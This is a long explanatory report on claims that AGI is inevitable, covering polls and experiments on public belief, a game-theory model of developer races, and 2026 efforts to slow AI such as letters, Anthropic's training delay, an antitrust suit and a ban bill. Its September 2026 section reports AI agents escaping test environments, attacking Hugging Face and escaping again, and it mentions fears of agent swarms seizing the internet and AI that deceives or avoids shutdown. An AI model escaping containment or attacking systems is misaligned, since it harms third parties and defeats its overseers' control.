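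In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, MIT Technology Review journalist Will Douglas Heaven (2025) compared belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory. He argued that nobody has defined AGI precisely, its expected date keeps moving, and believers feel they have seen a hidden truth, so no evidence can prove them wrong. He called a machine that can do everything "a dream, unmoored from reality". On this account, people believe in AGI because it satisfies a wish for transcendence, and they could go on believing without a financial incentive.

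Heaven's comparison to conspiracy theories was stronger when it was published in October 2025. The predicted arrival of AGI is no longer being pushed back under some definitions, since Mollick judged a year later that a model had almost met his. Conspiracy theorists also don't usually build the thing they believe in and let outsiders test it. The comparison still works for claims that no test could settle, such as the promise that AGI will solve every human problem.

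James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, calls the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power" in his December 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. He argues that by warning of a catastrophe that only they understand, executives become the natural guardians against it and make public debate look like a luxury. When technology leaders say that nobody can stop progress, he writes, they mean "you can't stop us". He traces this way of thinking from the nuclear strategists of the RAND Corporation through the Rationalists to effective altruists, who funded research on AI risk and took jobs in government.

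O'Sullivan calls the resulting structure "feudal", which fits oddly with neoliberalism. Neoliberal companies are supposed to compete for customers, whereas the executives he describes claim a right to rule based on special knowledge. He therefore wants citizens' assemblies with real authority over particular uses of AI, and a requirement that developers demonstrate safety before they release anything, while Morozov wanted public money for culture and education. Nationalising OpenAI would not satisfy O'Sullivan if the same experts still made the decisions.

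O'Sullivan offers weaker evidence. He writes that executives say AGI is coming "whether we like it or not", but doesn't name any who said it. He also argues that they keep predicting AGI in five to twenty years, which is soon enough to attract money but far enough off to avoid accountability. In 2026 some of them announced that AGI had arrived, which is hard to explain if predicting it for later was protecting them.

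O'Sullivan's best example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Altman because its members doubted his candour. Staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and within days Altman was back and most of the board had gone. O'Sullivan concludes that "it was never about saving humanity; it was about profit". That is a fair description of who won, but the directors had risked the company's future to remove the man its investors wanted, so at least some people at the top of OpenAI were not putting profit first.

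## Surveys and experiments on public belief

O'Sullivan translates "nobody can stop progress" as "you can't stop us", implying that such talk discourages people who hear it. Other critics say so directly. *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining* argues that stories of AI's inevitability "diminish our agency", and *How to be ‘anti-AI’ in the 21st century* (2025) describes an "overwhelming sense" that there is no alternative. If these critics are right, people who think AGI is inevitable will stop asking for alternatives.

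For that to happen, many people would have to believe that AGI is inevitable, and the belief would have to make them ask for less. A poll can measure the belief, but learning its effects would require an experiment in which researchers change the belief in randomly chosen people and compare what they ask for with what everyone else asks for.

People may also stop asking for change for different reasons. Someone who has come to like the idea of AGI will tell a pollster they are happy with it, while someone who has given up will still complain to the pollster but won't bother to sign a petition.

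### What Americans expected in 2025

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI and organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause, commissioned the most detailed survey, which polled 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 75% expected somebody to develop "expert-level AI", meaning autonomous systems as good as skilled professionals at a wide range of tasks, and 15% expected something to prevent it. For "superhuman AI" the figures were 67% and 23%.

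In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 73% of respondents supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and 64% supported an immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe. If 75% expected expert-level AI, then at least 39% both expected it and wanted a pause, which is more than half of those who expected it.

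People who knew more about AI were more likely to expect it and also more likely to want it held back:

| Score on a test of what AI can do | Expected expert-level AI | Wanted it banned, or halted until proven safe |
|---|---|---|
| High | 86% | 71% |
| Moderate | 74% | 58% |
| Low | 59% | 45% |

This is the opposite of what the critics would predict, but the test may have favoured people who worry about AI. Its correct answers included the claims that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, which such people are more likely to believe.

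The wording matters in other ways. Before answering, respondents read that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were "actively working" on expert-level AI, which probably made such AI seem more likely. They rated each approach to regulation separately, so they could support conflicting approaches. Among people who worked in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavy regulation, so some must have supported both. The institute's headline that only 5% support the status quo includes only those who wanted AI "as quickly as possible". Another 12% or so were happy for companies to develop expert-level AI through normal business processes, which is arguably closer to the status quo.

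The survey also measured expectation rather than belief in inevitability. A person can expect a company to build expert-level AI and still think that Congress could stop it. The 15% who expected it to be prevented included both people who thought the technology would fail and people who thought governments would step in, but respondents were not asked whether governments could step in.

Expectations of AGI may also be lower elsewhere. In *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) surveyed 1,026 people in Sweden and found that 82.6% expected AI to bring medical breakthroughs, but far fewer expected AGI.

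### Polls on the pace of AI

Pollsters that don't campaign on AI have found a similar wish for restraint. In February 2026, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In a YouGov (2026) poll for The Economist on 9–11 May, 71% thought AI was moving too fast. In another YouGov poll three weeks later, 65% did.

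Opinion probably didn't soften that fast. The three answers in the first YouGov poll add up to 100%, but about 12% of people in the second gave none of them. Excluding those people and the 16% who told Pew they weren't sure, the shares who thought AI was moving too fast are 75% in the Pew poll and 71% and 74% in the two YouGov polls.

Ipsos' *Americans think they need to keep up with AI*, from March 2026, comes closest to Morozov's complaint about adaptation. It reports that 66% thought AI development needed to slow down and 76% thought people needed to keep up with it. At least 42% must have agreed with both. Morozov might see the 76% as people who have accepted that they must adjust to the technology. But someone can take a course in AI tools to keep a job and also vote for a candidate who promises to slow AI down. (Ipsos had earlier found that 80% of Americans think the world in general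 is changing too fast, so some of the 66% may not have had much against AI in particular.)

Some survey questions make caution too easy to choose, because few people will say they are against being careful. In a Fox News poll, for example, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to manage risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Support for caution was about as high when a Gallup question included a drawback, with 80% wanting the government to keep rules for AI safety even if AI then developed more slowly. The campaign group Public Citizen cites that result in *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026).

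Most Americans haven't accepted the benefit claim either. In YouGov's early May poll, 64% thought it unlikely that AI would create economic gains that benefit everyone. YouGov also found that 60% would oppose a data centre in their community, while the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found 49% against new ones in their area and 30% neutral.

### Why the polls can't show cause

Suppose that 64% of people support a pause today, and that 75% would if everyone thought governments could stop AGI. Belief in inevitability would then be reducing support for a pause by 11 points, and today's polls would have the same results they have now.

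The belief could also increase support for regulation, because people who expect AGI have more reason to want rules for it than people who think it will never exist. Or a third factor could produce both attitudes. For example, reading about AI every day may lead a person both to expect more from it and to fear it more.

### Experiments with forecasts and speeches

Several experiments have varied what people read about AI, but not whether they believed anyone could stop it. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly divided 2,440 US adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts predicted AI could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. Each of these groups saw a different date for this, either 2026, 2030 or 2060. The control group saw no date.

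Support for policies such as retraining, a basic income and limits on automation barely changed, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about losing jobs, perhaps because it was easier to believe. (The university's article also says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to reconcile with this.)

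Support for those policies didn't drop in the three groups that read a forecast of AI's arrival, which is some evidence against the critics' claim that such forecasts make people give up. But the forecasts differed in when AI would arrive and didn't say whether anyone could prevent it, and people in the control group may already have expected AI to arrive.

A much larger experiment tested the effect of political speeches. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, conducted in October and November 2024. Some respondents read a statement by an invented politician who was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about AI and automation. The optimist predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology. The pessimist predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect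 workers. The balanced politician called the future uncertain and promised to do both.

Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% said they would sign one of three petitions on the website Change.org. The statements changed those figures as follows, in percentage points:

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
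| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

The optimistic result gives the critics some support, because hearing that AI will be good for the economy made people slightly less likely to want anything done about it. But that statement was about AI's benefits, which a politician can promise without claiming that AI is unstoppable.

More surprisingly, people who read a balanced forecast, which said the future was uncertain, wanted more intervention but were less willing to sign for it. So people can become less willing to sign without believing that anything is inevitable. The politician's promise to deal with the problem may have reassured them, and the design can't separate the effect of that promise from that of the forecast.

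Battiston and colleagues also show why researchers should measure what people do. Almost 43% of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% signed. About two months later, 2,991 of the respondents answered a second survey, and their policy views no longer differed according to which statement they had read. Between the two surveys, Donald Trump won an election and the German government fell.

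An experiment from before ChatGPT suggests that the threat of automation does little by itself to make people demand redistribution. Jeffrey (2021), in *Automation and the future of work*, surveyed 2,500 people in the UK. Making them feel more vulnerable to automation either left their support for redistribution unchanged or lowered it. Support rose, especially among the more educated, when they also read rhetoric that made the resulting inequality seem unfair. Calling something unfair usually implies that somebody could have acted differently, which a claim of inevitability denies. Jeffrey didn't test whether such claims affect support for redistribution, but the result makes it more plausible that they would.

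### What people do with certainty

Psychologists have studied how the apparent likelihood of an outcome affects how desirable people find it, though not for AI. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, surveyed 288 people just before the American presidential election of 2000 and varied how likely a victory for George W. Bush or Al Gore appeared. In another study, 203 students rated possible changes in tuition fees. When people cared about the outcome, they found it more desirable the more likely it seemed, even if they hadn't wanted it.

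Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, found a sharper difference between how people react to certain changes and to likely ones. They told some of 76 students that the government would definitely lower speed limits in cities. They told others that it would do so if a majority of officials voted for the change, which they probably would. Compared with students who read about neither plan, those told the change was certain liked lower limits more, and those told it was only likely tended to like them less. The effects were strongest among frequent drivers.

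In a second study, 258 Americans read about a ban on using phones while driving. Those who read that the ban was certain to take effect in the United States said they cared less about using a phone at the wheel. When the ban was only probable, people said they cared more, even when they read that the chance of officials rejecting it was "quite small". Reading about a ban in India had neither effect.

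If people respond to AGI the same way, Vinge's certainty that it will come would make them accept it, while Altman's "probably" would make them resist it. That would also explain how most Americans can expect advanced AI and still want to slow it down, since they may expect it without being sure of it.

But both studies were small, with about 25 people in each group in the first and about 32 in the second, so they need repeating with far more people. Part of the theory behind them is also in doubt. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* reports that a large replication contradicted a main prediction of dissonance theory, which says that people change their attitudes to fit what they have done. Laurin and colleagues also thought some changes might be too abhorrent to rationalise. AGI may be one of them, since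 some people think it could kill them, whereas a speed limit adds a few minutes to a drive.

Acceptance may also come later, when a change takes effect. In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), Laurin found that people in San Francisco viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favourably once it was in force than when they were only expecting it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, American support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court decided Roe v. Wade, but attitudes shifted less after the court legalised same-sex marriage.

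There is little sign so far that Americans are warming to AI as it becomes part of their lives. Confidence that AI would act in the public interest was 46% in August 2026, almost unchanged since late 2024, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026). Over that period, confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. The change of government in Washington may have influenced both groups more than anything AI did.

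### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have randomly varied whether people think AGI is inevitable. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (2026), an experiment that ran in June 2026, may come close, but its public registration doesn't describe the content of the videos participants watched. Its listed main outcomes include support for regulation and expectations about jobs, but not whether people think anyone could stop AI.

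A decisive study would give everyone the same description of AGI, including its arrival date, benefits and dangers. One group would then read that AGI is certain to arrive whatever governments do, and another that it is very likely but governments could still prevent it. A control group would read only the description. Researchers would check that the passages had changed people's beliefs, then ask participants how much they liked the idea of AGI and which policies they supported, including a pause, help for displaced workers, and money for schools and libraries.

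They would also ask whether people thought that acting together could work. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) has a question they could adapt, which asks people how far they agree that society can realistically make AI less biased. Finally, participants would get a chance to do something, such as write to a lawmaker, in a way that let researchers link each message to what its sender had read. The possible results would mean different things:

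| People who read that AGI is certain, compared with the other groups | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Like AGI more and support a pause less | They are rationalising it |
| Dislike it as much, but write fewer messages | They have given up |
| Support a pause less and help for workers more | They are adapting, as Morozov fears |
| Support a pause as much and write as many messages | The critics are wrong about the public |

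To have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point fall from 64%, the study would need about 4,000 people in each group, or 12,000 in all, slightly more than Battiston and colleagues surveyed. A second survey some months later would show whether the effect lasted.

Even then, the result would apply only to the public, and the critics also worry about lawmakers. In the Senate hearings that Leach studied, Blumenthal dismissed a pause by predicting that it wouldn't happen. Around the same time, in an August 2023 YouGov poll for an advocacy group, cited by Public Citizen, 72% of voters said they preferred to slow AI down. Belief in inevitability may therefore discourage legislators more than it discourages voters. Researchers could repeat the experiment with legislators, but the United States has only about 7,400 state legislators, too few to reveal a small effect even if all of them took part.

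## Attempts to slow or stop AGI development

When Blumenthal told the Senate in 2023 that a pause wasn't going to happen, nobody with the power to impose one had tried. Since then, campaigners, AI researchers, chief executives and members of Congress have tried to slow the technology down. If AGI is inevitable, they should fail however hard they try. But their failure wouldn't prove that AGI is inevitable, since companies might be racing only because each expects the others to.

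### How belief can make a race

In a hypothetical game, two developers must each decide whether to hold back or race, without knowing what the other will do. Their payoffs are measured in units that cover profit, safety and anything else they care about. If both hold back, each gets 4. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, the racer gets 3 and the other gets 0.

If *p* is the chance that the other developer holds back, then holding back is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better only if *p* is more than 2/3. A developer who puts the chance at 60% expects 2.4 from holding back and 2.6 from racing, and so races. If the other developer reasons the same way, both get 2 when they could have had 4. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each player would hold back if assured that the other would too.

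Now suppose that racing is worth 5 to a developer if the other holds back. If *p* is the probability that the other holds back, racing is worth 2 + 3*p* on average, which is always more than the 4*p* from holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which a developer does better by racing even when certain that the other will hold back. But if a government imposes a fine of 2 for racing, racing is worth only 3*p*, and holding back is better for any *p* above zero.

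| Game | Racing alone pays | Both racing pays each | Holding back is best if *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance game | 3 | 2 | more than 2/3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 | never |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a penalty of 2 | 3 | 0 | above zero |

If AI developers are playing an assurance game, in which each would stop if it expected the others to, critics are right that talk of inevitability does harm. An executive who announces that nobody will stop gives every rival a reason to continue. Proponents are still right that a company that expects its rivals to race would be foolish to hold back alone, but they can't treat the race as inevitable when their own statements help cause it.

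If AGI development is a prisoner's dilemma, critics can't slow or stop it just by changing how people talk about it. But AGI still wouldn't be inevitable, because a penalty for developing it would change the result. Proponents of inevitability would have to show that governments can't impose such a penalty, perhaps because governments face the same dilemma with each other.

Preventing a race is harder in reality than in the game for two reasons. Regulators may not catch every developer that races, and if they caught only half, the fine would have to be 4 to have the same effect. There are also more than two developers. If a company has five rivals, and each independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all five will is only 59%.

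### The letters of 2023 and 2025

In March 2023, a letter from the Future of Life Institute asked AI labs to pause for six months. The labs did not agree, and no government imposed a pause. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his AI company xAI less than four months later. The institute's *Statement* (2026) acknowledges that the labs did not heed the campaigners.

The letter was a weak test of whether AGI is inevitable. It set no penalty for ignoring it, and most of the people who signed it didn't run AI companies, so OpenAI could learn very little from their signatures about what Google would do.

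In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so researchers would have learned little about alignment from studying them. He compares it to learning human psychology from bacteria. But the letter also asked governments to build institutions for overseeing AI, which didn't require better models to study. Starting that work in 2023 would have helped, since Anthropic now says that the world needs ways to check whether a rival has really paused and doesn't have decades to develop them.

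*Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), from Milton Mueller's Internet Governance Project, is more dismissive. It points out that three years after the letter, humans still exist and American unemployment is only 4.3%. That counts against predictions of disaster by 2026, but it is little evidence about the future models that most supporters of a pause were worried about.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised another statement, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not. Unlike the six-month pause proposed in the first letter, this prohibition could last indefinitely if scientists never agreed. Like the first letter, the statement had no legal force.

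### AI companies ask for a brake

Anthropic itself raised the idea of a pause on 4 June 2026, in *When AI builds itself* by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. They reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems in May, and warned that AI might soon design its own successors without human help (recursive self-improvement). They wrote that this "is not inevitable" and that the world should have the option to slow down or temporarily pause. They expected that Anthropic would pause if other leading developers did too and there were reliable ways to verify it.

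A developer in an assurance game would make this offer, but so might one in a prisoner's dilemma, who would lose nothing by making it and might persuade rivals to stop. Favaro and Clark acknowledge that the incentive to cheat quietly is "enormous", since a developer that carries on while others pause could take the lead.

For a real pause, Favaro and Clark say that several rich labs in several countries would have to stop on the same terms and be able to check on one another. Someone would also have to decide what triggers the pause and what ends it. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and the chips have many other uses. Favaro and Clark cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that countries can verify such agreements, but say that the methods and trust behind them took decades to develop. One lab could pause immediately, but they think this would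 mostly change which lab was ahead.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who opposes slowing down, thought Anthropic could do more on its own to slow AI development. Willison (2026) quotes his suggestion that the lab with the best model should let everyone else use that model but not use it for its own frontier AI research. Howard said the frontier would then "by definition" stop advancing, but a rival could advance it by using the model to build a better one. His charge of inconsistency is stronger, because Anthropic was asking for a slowdown while using its best model to speed up its own work.

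In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. It said that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed, but none of the signatories promised to slow down. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helped to establish "common knowledge" that the companies might need to coordinate. Such knowledge is valuable in an assurance game because each company learns that senior people at its rivals also want a way to slow down.

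### September 2026

By September, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that models had broken out of testing environments and into real computer systems. In OpenAI's case, a large group of AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned on 8 September. He wrote on X that both companies were racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". MPR News reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.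 The resignation probably did not slow development, since a company can replace one researcher, but it made the race front-page news.

Four days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what badly aligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside every frontier company with roughly the access employees have, and Anthropic immediately committed to admitting them. He also wanted companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He said pacing did not mean halting, and that progress would "still seem fast".

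In January he had called substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", but eight months later he was asking for a slowdown. He may have had good reasons to change his mind, but the reversal shows how unreliable such forecasts are when the person making them helps decide what happens.

Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", and Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Altman also said he would commit to similar outside oversight. Jensen Huang opposed a slowdown. His company, Nvidia, sells the chips that AI companies train their models on, so he has an interest in faster training.

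President Trump was also unpersuaded, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" and that people were raising fears about things that won't happen. If he is right about the benefits of winning, racing while others hold back would bring far greater benefits than holding back together. The world would then be in a prisoner's dilemma that friendly statements can't solve.

### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). They claimed that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would give customers less for their money. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs dated most of the coordination to 12 September, when the chief executives publicly endorsed Amodei's essay, and saw the July statement as an earlier stage of it.

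Musk's three words look thin as an agreement because they don't say how much anyone should slow down or when. But even a weak lawsuit can discourage companies from making a firmer one. Suppose that modest legal costs reduce the value of holding back together from 4 to 3 in the assurance game. If a developer thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2 + *p*. Racing is then at least as good for any *p*, so even complete trust would give the developer no reason to prefer holding back.

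According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs say they don't object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress or the White House for rules. Amodei had anticipated the legal problem and wrote that it would help if the government mediated talks between the labs, "or at least" enabled them. Both sides think the government should have a role, but Amodei wants it to permit an agreement between companies, while the plaintiffs want it to make the rules.

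A company can still stop without an agreement if continuing would endanger the company itself. On 26 September Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its agents had again escaped from a secure environment. In the game, a developer that holds back alone gets nothing, but a real developer whose agents are attacking strangers may avoid lawsuits, public anger or worse by pausing.

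### The Sanders–Casar bill

On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. It was the only proposal that year to threaten developers with prison, with sentences of up to 20 years for some violations. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI.

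This is the penalty in the game, and it could work even if every developer would prefer to race. But the United States can't imprison a developer in Shanghai, so a ban at home might leave a foreign rival racing alone. The definition of superintelligence is also open to dispute. The bill covers a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability" or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Prosecutors might say that a model already exceeds human ability if it solves problems no mathematician could, and its developer's lawyers would reply that it still can't do a junior researcher's job.

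The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, although polls had long shown that most Americans wanted AI development to slow down. It will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027 unless it passes before then. If it fails, legislators will have chosen not to restrain AI, rather than tried and found that they couldn't.

### The White House accord and China

On 29 September AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Amodei says the accord also recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

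Teams and auditors don't limit how fast anyone develops AGI, but they could make a later limit easier to agree on. A company is more likely to hold back if it trusts an auditor's report that its rivals are doing the same.

Talks with China have been more tentative. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States would propose a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents, Stan reported in October in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (2026). In November Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

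A warning system might stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't require either country to slow down. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 but didn't sign a treaty limiting their long-range nuclear missiles until 1972. If AI diplomacy also took nine years, the first limits would arrive in 2035.

### Anthropic's training delay

Anthropic went further on its own in November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that make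 up a trained model) from theft.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By his figures, the delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China if every American company joined. Anthropic had gone public only 11 days before the announcement, and it held back alone, contrary to the claim that competition makes restraint impossible.

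But it didn't hold back by much. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026) says in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the model behind this figure probably underestimates the effect slightly. The effect is much shorter than the six-week delay because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can keep finding better training methods during the delay, then use them when the run starts. Amodei and Lifland may both be right, since six weeks can be a long time for a company with a product to sell and still barely change when AI becomes dangerous.

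Under another measure, which attracted less attention but may do more, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop the next one. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up as AI research became automated, the wait would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland estimates this would delay automation of AI research by about two months and automation of white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

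These are median results from a model with very wide ranges. The longer wait also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Still, the results suggest that a rule about how companies use their models can achieve more than a much longer delay to one training run. But if only Anthropic waits, OpenAI could get there first.

### Pacing as a way to keep building

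Amodei still wants to build AGI. In November he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*), almost the same pairing as Altman's "possible or desirable" in 2023. He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can make it safe. Like Altman's, these reasons support the claim that stopping is undesirable, but don't show that it is infeasible. He added that if Anthropic no longer believed AI could be safe, "we would stop".

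Critics say that a slowdown designed by the industry protects the goal people should be questioning. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence and encouraging others to race too. Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top". A leading company adopts good safety practices, and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. But he admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that the strategy still works to some extent from second place. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic could set a good example without trying to lead.

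Morozov would have a broader objection, because pacing takes AGI for granted just as the "Manhattan Project for A.I. Safety" did.

Amodei replies that extra time would help even people who don't share his goal. He thinks that another year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger, and that society would have longer to debate how to use AI. The laws he wants would let the government veto both the training and the release of dangerous models. A government could use that power to stop AGI development altogether, whatever Amodei intended, and embedded evaluators could help enforce a ban as easily as a slowdown.

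That answers the objection that pacing is useless to people who want to stop, but only if the laws pass. Until then, Anthropic decides how long to wait and what would count as evidence that AI can't be safe. Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough anyway. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, use the pause to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing.

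### Whether a ban would need mass surveillance

At The New York Times' DealBook Summit on 18 November, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. He said he used to favour narrow technical rules, but that companies had blocked them for years and the country now needed "a more blunt intervention". Constantin (2026) reported in *DealBook AGI panel* that Hendrycks would exempt specialised systems such as AlphaFold and voice models. Companies could keep selling their existing models, and would spend the pause making them more secure and helping to protect critical infrastructure.

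His plan goes some way towards the alternatives that critics of AGI-ism want, because it would stop the largest general models while letting specialised tools improve. (He also said that, apart from Google, the leading labs put few people on health care because they earn their money from coding. At some, he said, the health team is one person or nobody. That sits awkwardly with the cures their leaders promise.)

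Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink and now runs Science Corporation, said on the same panel that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". If he is right, a ban would take away much of the freedom that some people fear losing to AGI.

Hendrycks's proposal doesn't obviously require this. The largest training runs need enormous data centres, which only a few companies can afford. Inspectors could monitor those buildings, their chips and their power use without reading anybody's email. International inspectors already check uranium enrichment plants without watching everyone who owns a centrifuge.

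The exemptions make inspection harder, however. A company allowed to sell its existing models can keep all its chips, and could use some to serve customers while secretly training a new model on the rest. Inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were. That would be intrusive for the company, but would fall far short of surveillance of the public.

Hodak's argument becomes much stronger if the ban is meant to last, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. If a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today and that number falls by two-thirds each year, it would need about 1,200 chips after four years, which would fit in an ordinary office building, and only two after ten years. To enforce the ban by then, a government would have to monitor a vast number of computers or have restricted research into more efficient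 training years earlier.

Building AGI could also lead to surveillance. Favaro and Clark warn that even AI that still needs human direction could let authoritarian governments monitor whole populations. A fair comparison would therefore weigh the inspections that a ban requires against the surveillance that powerful AI would make cheap. A ban lasting a few years, enforced by inspectors in a few hundred large data centres, looks like the smaller threat to privacy. For a permanent ban, the answer depends on whether governments can also slow the research that makes training cheaper.
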